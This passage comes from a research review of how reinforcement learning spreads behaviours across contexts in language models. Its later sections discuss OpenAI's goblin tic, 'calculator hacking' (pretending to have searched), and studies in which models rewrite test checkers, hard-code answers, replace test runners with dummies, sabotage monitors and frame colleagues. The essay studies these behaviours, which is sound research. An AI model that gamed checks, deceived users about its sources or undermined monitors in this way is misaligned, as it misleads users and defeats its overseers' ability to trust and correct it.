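where *R* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. Every correct output gains by the same factor, *a* = e^(1/β), relative to every incorrect one. If the base model answers a question correctly with probability *Q*, the trained model does so with probability

*aQ* / (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

The log-odds of a correct answer therefore rise by exactly 1/β on every question. With *a* = 100, a probability of 10% becomes 92%, and one in a million becomes about one in 10,000. A probability of zero stays at zero. The gain in probability is largest when *Q* is about 9%, and it shrinks towards zero as *Q* approaches 1.

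The theorem's limits are weaker in practice. Developers often set β very low or drop the penalty. At β = 0.001, a value in real use, *a* would be e^1000, which is large enough to turn almost any non-zero probability into near certainty. The practical limit is then whether the model ever samples a correct answer during training. The theorem also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on easier questions can make correct answers to a harder one common enough to sample.

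Ni and colleagues also trained small transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what pre-training had contained. The tasks were string puzzles in which one operation replaces each character with its partner in a fixed mapping and another moves the first character to the end. Models that had seen only one-step and two-step replacement puzzles in pre-training scored zero on three-step puzzles, even after GRPO. When pre-training included some three-step puzzles, GRPO on two-step puzzles raised three-step accuracy, but GRPO on one-step puzzles did not.

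The results for combined operations were similar. Models that had practised each operation only on its own scored zero on puzzles that mixed the two, and GRPO did not help. When mixed puzzles made up 2.5% of pre-training, the models solved 75% of them before RL, and GRPO added up to ten percentage points.

One test kept the logic of the puzzles the same and changed only the characters, for example from upper-case to lower-case letters. GRPO on the original characters made performance on the new ones worse. This seems to favour similarity over usefulness, because the skill was equally useful with both sets of characters, but the lack of positive transfer is not surprising. The models already solved 98% of the original puzzles, so nearly every attempt earned the same reward and GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce.

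Models that had seen only two-step and three-step puzzles were an exception to the rule that a model scoring zero before reinforcement learning still scores zero after it. They scored zero on one-step puzzles, but GRPO on those puzzles raised their accuracy by about 6%. The models already had the skill, since a single step is part of every longer solution, but they scored zero because they did not stop after one step.

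### How much exposure does transfer need?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pre-training in a setting closer to ordinary language. They generated arithmetic word problems from abstract diagrams showing which quantities depend on which others. The same diagram could become a problem about animals in zoos or schools in cities. Each problem took 2 to 20 arithmetic operations to solve, and the researchers counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate step was right.

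In the main experiment, models with 100 million parameters were pre-trained on zoo problems of every length, but only on the simplest school problems, those with two operations. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL failed to extend the models' reasoning to them. When they made up 1%, RL succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

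This experiment shows what reward can build on, but it does not strictly measure transfer, because half the RL problems were school problems and the model was rewarded for solving them. Two further experiments included runs with only zoo problems in RL. In one, school problems of every length made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, and RL on zoo problems substantially improved performance on school problems. In the other, school problems made up 1% of the pre-training data, but all of them had two operations, and RL on zoo problems alone had little effect on school problems. Performance on school problems improved sharply only when they made up about 10% of the RL data.

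Comparing these two runs gives better evidence for the similarity hypothesis than the 1% threshold does. Multi-step reasoning was equally useful on school problems in both runs, but they differed in whether pre-training had already connected that kind of reasoning with schools. A few varied examples made this connection better than many simple ones. However, the two models probably differed in their ability to solve school problems before RL, so different base rates may explain part of the contrast.

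Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They used pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. On problems within the range of pre-training, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but left pass@128 unchanged, as expected if RL only selects among existing behaviours. After pre-training on problems with up to 10 operations, the model almost never solved those with 15 to 20. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on the 15-to-20-operation problems by up to 42 points.

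In that sense RL created an ability by chaining together operations the model already knew. The improvement in the probability of correct solutions shrank smoothly as problem lengths got further from those used in RL, much like the generalisation gradients psychologists found in pigeons.

### Improvement from random rewards

If RL mostly selects existing behaviours, even an uninformative reward might bring some of them out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward. Under spurious rewards, the share of its solutions that used "code reasoning" (writing program code without running it) rose from 65% to over 90%.

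Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this asymmetry favours behaviours that were already common, even when the reward carries no information. Random rewards often failed to help other model families, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which fits the idea that the outcome depends on the model's existing behaviours.

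Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) later disputed this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the same model, and that accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because it compares only sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in random directions and tends to cancel out, whereas a small but consistent bias could accumulate.

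Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The improvement from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvement. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall solutions.

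Chen and colleagues doubt that memorised problems fully explain why random rewards help. In their experiments, random rewards improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's outputs, but not a smaller Qwen maths model that had probably also been trained on the test problems. They conclude that only strong models benefit. But the Llama model's predecessors also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this comparison does not rule out memorisation.

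Their mathematical account is also incomplete. It measures how much of the advantage that should go to correct answers is lost when rewards are random. On average, all of it is lost, however strong the model is. The account can explain why strong models are disrupted less, but not why they improve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

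The random-reward result therefore gives limited support to the view that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the model already has. The increase in code reasoning shows that a habit can become more common without being the reason for the reward, and the differences between model families suggest that earlier training matters. But the increase occurred on the kind of problem used in training, so it is weak evidence about transfer to dissimilar contexts.

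### Rare moves in chess

RL does more than strengthen what a model already prefers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess, where researchers can list every legal move and estimate the probability the model assigns to it before and after RL. They pre-trained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then trained them on puzzles with GRPO. A solution earned reward only if every move was correct.

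On easy test puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, which Shen and colleagues call tail discovery. They describe such moves as nearly absent before RL, but a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a model choosing at random would give each one a probability of only about 3%. Reweighting can easily promote a move from this range. For example, multiplying the odds of a 4% move by 20 raises its probability to about 45%.

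Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL sharpens the policy uniformly, giving more probability to whichever move was already most likely in every position. A uniform rule fitted poorly, explaining between 56% and 68% of the variation in the moves' log-probabilities at different stages of RL, and the amount of sharpening varied widely between positions. This contradicts the claim that RL simply exaggerates existing preferences. The result is compatible with reweighting by reward, which can raise a rare correct move above a common wrong one, and with the similarity hypothesis, which allows rare behaviours to spread.

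One finding from the chess study counts against usefulness as the explanation for carry-over. On hard puzzles, RL also became more likely to strengthen a wrong move that the model already preferred. The test positions did not appear in training, so the model received no reward for these moves. A tendency that was rewarded on the training puzzles seems to have carried over to positions where it led to failure. The study did not measure how similar those positions were to the training puzzles, so it cannot show that similarity caused the carry-over.

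Across 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, models that predicted human moves better after pre-training also performed better after RL. The rank correlation between prediction error and later performance was −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL computation and −0.99 at the largest, so more RL did not erase the differences from pre-training. A similar pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These results show that the quality of pre-training affects what RL can achieve, but they do not show which contexts a behaviour will spread to.

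### Transfer from mathematics to general knowledge

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* challenges the similarity hypothesis more directly. It concludes that neither overlapping data nor task similarity can explain how RL on mathematics improves performance in other areas. After RL on maths problems alone, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 20.1% to 50.5% on a common-sense test and from 78.5% to 89.5% on a science test. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 86.9% to 90.7% on the same science test but fell from 77.6% to 76.1% on common sense.

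The study did not measure how similar the tasks were inside the base model, so the claim about task similarity rests on differences in subject matter. The tasks had much in common in other ways. All five tests outside mathematics were question-answering tests, and the skills they share with maths problems could include following the required format and settling on an answer. The common-sense test offers five options per question, so Qwen3-4B's original score was no better than guessing. Part of the model's large improvement may have come from learning to use knowledge it already had.

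The study's experiments on internal features, described earlier, support that reading, since they suggest that RL selected an ability more than it created one. Using questions that only the RL-trained model answered correctly, the researchers selected the features that RL had strengthened on all five tests, 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of the wrong answers to those questions. The researchers conclude that the base models had the necessary knowledge but did not naturally activate the processes that use it.

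These findings rule out a version of the similarity hypothesis in which behaviour spreads only between tasks on the same subject. They are compatible with the usefulness hypothesis, and also with a version of the similarity hypothesis based on internal representations, since a model can use the same features for maths problems and general-knowledge questions.

The shared features don't confirm the representational version either, because the researchers found them by looking at cases where transfer had already succeeded. To check this version fairly, researchers would measure how much each test activates the same features as maths problems in the base model, then use that overlap to predict the improvement on each test. If the model improved as much on tests with little overlap as on those with a lot, that would count against the representational version too.

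## How did rewarded habits spread through OpenAI's deployed models?

Two habits in OpenAI's GPT-5 series show rewarded behaviour carrying over in deployed products. One was mentioning goblins, and the other was using a web browser to do sums while appearing to have searched. The goblin case is better documented and hard to explain by task usefulness. The browser case fits either hypothesis.

### The goblins

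OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the company's account of how its models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. A model with this habit might call a software bug a little goblin. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

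The habit was harder to overlook in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Gizmodo reported that some users complained "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation". A second internal analysis found the word concentrated among people who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The personality added a system prompt that told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published do not mention creatures.

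OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

The 76.2% figure counts datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was, and it does not show that the word itself earned the extra reward. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI describes the cause both as high rewards for creature metaphors and as rewards for a playful style that sometimes came with a verbal tic. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would distinguish between these explanations.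 The distinction makes little difference during training, because a policy-gradient update raises the probability of the whole output, including "goblin". It matters more for the remedy, because if the word merely accompanied playfulness, a new reward for playfulness could bring it back.

### A 78-fold gap and equal growth

The two percentages show how much more common goblins were in Nerdy responses than in others:

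(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. But in the samples OpenAI tracked during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

These findings are compatible because rates that grow by the same factor keep the same ratio. The shares and the 78-fold gap in the table are real, but the starting rates and the tripling are invented.

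| | Mentions per million responses of that kind | After tripling | Mentions in a million ChatGPT responses of all kinds | After tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 7,800 | 23,400 | 195 | 585 |
| Everything else | 100 | 300 | about 98 | about 293 |

Responses using the Nerdy personality contained two-thirds of all goblin mentions both before and after the rise. The increase in mentions per response was 78 times larger with Nerdy than without it, but there were so many more responses without it that they accounted for a third of the additional mentions. A habit can therefore look confined to one personality while also reaching many people who never chose that personality.

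For a rare behaviour, equal relative growth means an almost equal shift in log-odds, as in the earlier example of searches on sums and poems. By that measure, the Nerdy prompt did almost nothing to contain the effect of the reward. Context still strongly affected how often goblins appeared. If growth was equal throughout, most of the 78-fold gap must have existed before the training that OpenAI tracked. The gap most likely came from an association between playful, nerdy talk and goblins that the model formed in pre-training, although training of earlier models in the series could have contributed.

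The word's concentration in Nerdy is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread the word more evenly, but a playful prompt would probably draw out a fashionable word more often than a plain prompt would, whatever made the word fashionable. The audit of rewards and the tracking over training are better evidence that the Nerdy reward was responsible.

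The two measurements can also be combined only loosely. The 78-fold gap comes from ChatGPT traffic, where people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more about fantasy games. The growth figures come from samples taken during training, and the gap in those samples could have been larger or smaller than 78-fold.

The tracking also compared only two conditions. Testing the similarity hypothesis requires contexts with several degrees of similarity to the rewarded one, such as a request for a joke, a question about tax and a letter of condolence. The log-odds of a goblin mention might have risen less in requests that were less like Nerdy conversations, or they might have risen equally in all of them. Equal growth would be consistent with Tomihari's analysis, in which one part of the kernel makes a rewarded word slightly more likely in almost any context. It would suggest that fine differences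 in similarity matter little for a habit of this kind.

### Direct transfer and reused outputs

Goblins could have left the Nerdy personality by direct transfer, through the weights that the model uses in every context.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A playful style earns reward, and some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often during training. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT examples, and the model trained on them produces the tic even more readily. Developers can also use outputs as preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with the better one marked.

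Reuse, unlike transfer, doesn't require the new context to resemble the one where the habit was rewarded, or the habit to be useful there. Suppose an answer about tax mentions a goblin and enters the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt. The next model then learns directly to mention goblins in answers about tax.

Copying alone would not make mentions of goblins more frequent, however. If 8 in 10,000 outputs mention goblins and developers reuse a random sample as training data, a model that reproduces its examples faithfully will mention them at the same rate. For the rate to grow, some step has to favour outputs that mention goblins. The Nerdy reward could do this again in each new model, or developers could do it by keeping only the highest-scoring outputs. If such a step doubled the rate each time, it would rise from 8 to 64 in 10,000 after three rounds. Removing the reward at that point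 would stop the growth, but unfiltered reuse could keep the rate near 64 in 10,000.

The main evidence for direct transfer is that mentions of goblins rose during training even without the Nerdy prompt, where the Nerdy reward never applied. This would be conclusive if no other reward had favoured goblins and no reused outputs had entered that training. The audit makes the first condition plausible, since one reward stood out, but weak preferences in several other rewards could still have contributed.

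The main evidence for reuse is GPT-5.5's SFT data, in which OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This shows that later models had goblins to copy, but not how much the examples raised the rate of goblin mentions. It is also unclear why the other creatures appeared. The reward may have favoured creature metaphors in general, or only a few words whose associations brought in the others.

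Two changes in production give limited evidence of how the habit spread. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but retiring a personality removes a context without changing any weights, so the model had not unlearned anything. If the responses that would have used Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the same rate as all the others, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. GPT-5.5 then mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with Nerdy. That rise fits either route, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause and could have received both the faulty reward and the contaminated examples.

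Researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with the Nerdy reward alone, with the reused outputs alone, with both and with neither to estimate each route's share. OpenAI was instead reconstructing what had happened in a series of models that differed in many other ways. Even complete records might not give a unique answer, because the routes compound. Reused outputs contain goblins outside Nerdy partly because of direct transfer. If each route alone would double the rate and the two together would quadruple it, there is no single correct way to divide the increase between them.

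The investigation also started from words that people had noticed. A tic involving less memorable words could have spread in the same ways without anyone looking for it. OpenAI rightly concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

Besides retiring the personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. These measures address both routes, since removing the reward stops further reinforcement and filtering keeps new models from learning the habit from old outputs. However, a filter that relies on words alone also removes legitimate uses, such as relevant mentions of frogs.

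The changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI tested the model in its coding agent, Codex, employees immediately noticed the references to goblins. OpenAI then added an instruction to the developer prompt, the standing text that Codex gives the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

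This instruction changed the context but not the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it, for users who wanted the creatures back. It also joked that Codex is "quite nerdy", which amounts to an informal version of the similarity hypothesis, that a habit rewarded in a nerdy personality reappears in a nerdy product. Testing this would require comparing the habit's rate in Codex with its rate in a less nerdy setting, with the instruction removed from both.

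### Calculator hacking

The habit of using the browser as a calculator, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI attributes it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the reward depended on making a call and not on what the call retrieved, typing a sum into the browser would have earned as much reward as a real search and taken less work.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes the habit as reward hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report issued with that model, lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests another possible advantage, since a model may have to cite a web page it consults but has no source to cite for a calculation. However, the name is not evidence that the model used the calculator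 for this reason.

Calculator hacking became roughly thirty times rarer, or more, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then tripled by GPT-5.4. In GPT-5.1 it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases that OpenAI studied, which implies a rate above the 322 per 100,000 responses that Williams and colleagues recorded for fabricated facts in GPT-5.4. They found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4.

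OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that overall deception also fell, from 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. That measure combines many behaviours, such as inventing citations and claiming to work in the background, so it does not show how much of the fall came from less calculator hacking.

The later increase may not reflect a change in what the model had learned. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updates system prompts while a model is in use. The figures come from ChatGPT conversations without file attachments and exclude business accounts, the API and Codex. Another model did the labelling and could make mistakes.

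To simulate a deployment, the researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. An automated audit of GPT-5.1's replies in such a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before release. The habit had not yet appeared in the older model, so GPT-5.1 was probably not imitating examples from earlier in the same chat. *Where the goblins came from* reports no similar check, so models may sometimes have mentioned goblins because they had already come up in the conversation.

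The same method greatly underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect environment, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of at most about 2.5. GPT-5.4 therefore hacked at most about 4 times per 100,000 responses when simulated on conversations from its own deployment, around an eighth of the real rate.

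The researchers suspect such errors arose mainly because the simulation generated replies through a different technical pipeline from production. Neither the users' requests nor the model's weights can explain an eightfold difference of this kind. Similarity between contexts therefore has to include the tools and how they respond, as well as the topic. If an experiment measured only the topic, researchers could mistake the effect of a change in the browser for a failure of the behaviour to transfer.

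### How the two cases compare

The goblins and other creature metaphors belong in the "similar but useless" category. A question with the Nerdy prompt is similar to the same question without it on almost any measure. The metaphors earned extra reward with the prompt, but without it they had no obvious benefit and annoyed some users. The usefulness hypothesis therefore predicts that they would increase little or not at all without the prompt, but the relative increase was almost the same as with it.

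The usefulness hypothesis could still explain the spread if the goblins were mildly useful everywhere, perhaps because many people enjoy a little whimsy. In that case, rewards based on users' general preferences should also have favoured them. The audit did not single out any such reward, although a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The case is therefore good evidence that a habit can spread without being useful. It is weaker evidence that similarity determines how far the habit spreads, because OpenAI did not compare near contexts with distant ones or measure similarity in advance.

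Calculator hacking is harder to classify. ChatGPT conversations with a browser closely resemble training tasks with a browser, so the similarity hypothesis predicts that the habit will appear there. The model can mention a goblin in any reply, but it can only hack the calculator when it has a browser. The habit's two parts also differ in usefulness. Doing the sum in the browser may be of some use, but pretending to have searched does nothing for the user and may make an answer look better sourced than it is.

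If usefulness means helping the user, only the similarity hypothesis readily explains the pretence. But the pretence could also be useful to the model by fooling a grader into giving it reward. A reward-seeking model that could not tell whether anyone was grading a conversation might keep pretending after release.

Given the published rates, every case of calculator hacking could have involved reasoning about oversight. Williams and colleagues monitored GPT-5.2's chain of thought in real conversations and found such reasoning in 0.12% of them, or 120 per 100,000, which is about ten times the rate of calculator hacking in the same model. Checking the chain of thought in the calculator-hacking conversations would show whether they contain such reasoning, although a model can also pursue reward without writing about it.

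## Why does rewarding cheating, or good conduct, change behaviour on unrelated tasks?

The goblins were one habit appearing in new contexts, but rewarding one kind of behaviour can also change other kinds. A model that earns reward by cheating on coding tests may become more likely to lie or to sabotage a safety monitor, while one rewarded for honest medical advice may cheat less on coding tests. A leading explanation is that pre-training text links these traits, so strengthening one strengthens the others. The evidence for this is fairly strong when training rewards bad advice or good conduct, but much more mixed when it rewards cheating.

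### The trait-association hypothesis

The trait-association hypothesis is that kinds of good or bad conduct are similar to a model when they occur together in its pre-training text. In stories, news reports and online arguments, people who cheat often lie as well, so learning this link helps a model predict such text. Rewarding cheating may then strengthen lying too.

If a model is a mixture of policies, as described earlier, rewarding cheating could also increase lying by making a policy that does both more common. In an example with invented numbers, a model acts as a conscientious worker 95% of the time and as a corner-cutter 5% of the time. The worker never cheats and lies about its work in 1% of cases, while the corner-cutter cheats in 80% and lies in 40%. Overall, the model cheats in 4% of cases and lies in about 3%. If rewarding cheating raises the corner-cutter's share to 60%, cheating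 rises to 48% and lying to about 24%, even though lying was not rewarded.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed a mechanism of this kind. During pre-training, a model may learn many personas (characters with consistent traits), including some malicious ones. Training on bad answers strengthens the malicious personas because they make bad answers more likely, and the model then takes on the rest of their behaviour too.

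Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with RL as well as SFT. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for insecure code or for inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models gave more malicious answers to unrelated questions, and some wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward carries far less information than a set of example answers, the researchers suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

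Selfishness may spread in the same way. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one where a player decides how to split a sum with someone else. The player also gains by keeping the money in that test, so a general habit of maximising winnings could also explain the result. Cheating and lying allow a better test, because a model can lie in situations where it gains nothing.

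### From number puzzles to ordinary coding

Cheating has to carry over to new tasks before it can lead to other misconduct there. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the number puzzle Countdown. The model can edit two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, and another with a program that checks the solution. It earns the reward by filling in a correct solution, but also by changing the target number or rewriting the checker to approve anything. A separate check, not used in training, tests each solution against the original puzzle and so gives an exact count of the cheating.

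The study used eight open models with three to eight billion parameters. Only two learned to cheat when trained directly with RL. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, before RL. They kept every solution that passed the checker, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating.

The small share of cheats among the examples was enough to change the outcome for some models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started RL with almost no cheating but cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Some of this resistance seems to have come from the low share of cheats among the examples rather than their number. In a separate experiment with 2,000 solutions, Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% even when only 100 of them (5%)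 were cheats. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat from the original examples, Qwen2.5-7B barely cheated during RL, which fits the view that RL mostly amplifies behaviours a model already shows.

The researchers next tested three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models could see up to three test cases for each problem, and a monitoring model looked for solutions that just returned the expected answers to those cases. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% in its coding version. In Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after RL, so most of that model's cheating appeared during RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, the rates after RL were 10% to 14%.

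These rates count only solutions that passed, so they would rise if a model became worse at solving problems honestly, even if it cheated no more often. That is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because for every three dishonest passes, the number of honest ones would have to fall from 97 to about five to raise the rate from 3% to 38%. Penalising cheating during RL also reduced the HumanEval rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 38% to 15%, which suggests that the reward was largely responsible.

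Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit rewards, because Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checker in the puzzles but copied expected answers on HumanEval. But the monitor checked only for copied or hard-coded answers, so the study does not show whether rewriting the checker also carried over. The spread of cheating to HumanEval also fits the usefulness hypothesis, because the prompt there stated that only passing the tests counted, and cheating was a way to pass them.

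### The UK replication

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the coding tasks Anthropic uses for its own products. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other situations, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the tasks were public.

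In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom. They trained four open models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Three exploits worked: a solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report to read "passed".

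In the main setting, the system prompt described these exploits and told the model not to use them. Control models went through the same RL with the exploits disabled. All four models learned to cheat in most runs. The researchers then gave the models six misalignment tests adapted from Anthropic's study. The table shows a highly misaligned run for each of three models.

| Model | Open-ended questions | Questions about its goals and alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
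|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2% | 18% | 4.3% |
| Olmo 32B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% | 4.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B hardly differed from its control. The averages imply that the two tests missing from the table contributed almost nothing. For Olmo 32B, the four rates shown add up to 38.2, which divided by six gives the average of 6.4. Framing a colleague accounts for about 70% of that model's score, so the score reflects misconduct in one or two scenarios more than a broadly malicious character.

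In a second setting, the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 synthetic documents instead of the prompt. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. These are the highest rates in either setting, but the control model had also drifted towards misalignment, so it is unclear how much the cheating contributed. Olmo 32B became significantly more misaligned than its control. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B cheated but became less misaligned.

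Golechha and colleagues suggest memorisation as one explanation for the uneven results. With only three exploits that always work, a model can learn each one by rote without learning anything general about cheating. Two observations fit this explanation, though both rest on few runs. Describing the exploits in English led to more misalignment than giving the exact code, which a model could copy. Models trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy tended to discuss the exploit in their chain of thought, and they were more misaligned than models trained with the penalty. Models trained with it more often reasoned about solving the problem honestly and then cheated anyway, which may mean that they had memorised the exploit.

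The researchers also ask whether larger models would show more misalignment. The larger Olmo model did in the main setting, but in the GPT-OSS family the smaller model showed more. These models and tests may also show little emergent misalignment whatever its cause. Fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment, raised its average misalignment by only about four percentage points.

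### A habit of pleasing graders

Cheating might spread because the model has learned to produce whatever a grader will score highly. In that case, misconduct should appear where there seems to be a score to gain and be rare elsewhere. Trait association, by contrast, predicts some misconduct even where there seems to be nothing to gain.

Results from Wang and colleagues look more like a model learning to please its grader. They compared a version of o3-mini that had learned during RL to tamper with coding tests about 80% of the time with a copy trained under a stricter grader. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, which consists largely of open-ended questions and requests for advice. But the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that conflicted with its assigned objective, both of which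 could look like success to a careless grader.

The clearest evidence against trait association comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that required many different exploits, which the models had to discover themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

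After training, both models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess match against a strong program. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests both before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor. Personality tests showed no clear change either. Both models do become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, so they are capable of emergent misalignment.

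Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of exploits and a mild preference for using them. They do not think the models became general reward-seekers, which should cheat about equally wherever they can raise a score. The models cheated mainly on tasks like those in training and often missed easy exploits elsewhere. In one maze task, they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, although they exploited it when they found it. This pattern fits similarity between contexts better than trait association or a general habit of pleasing graders.

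The study also weakens the memorisation explanation for the UK results, since more varied exploits came with less misalignment. The researchers caution, though, that longer or better-tuned training might have had broader effects. They also suggest that the synthetic documents in Anthropic's experiment may have led the model to treat reward hacking as a single trait associated with malice. If so, ordinary pre-training text may link cheating on code to other misconduct only weakly.

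### Rewarding good conduct

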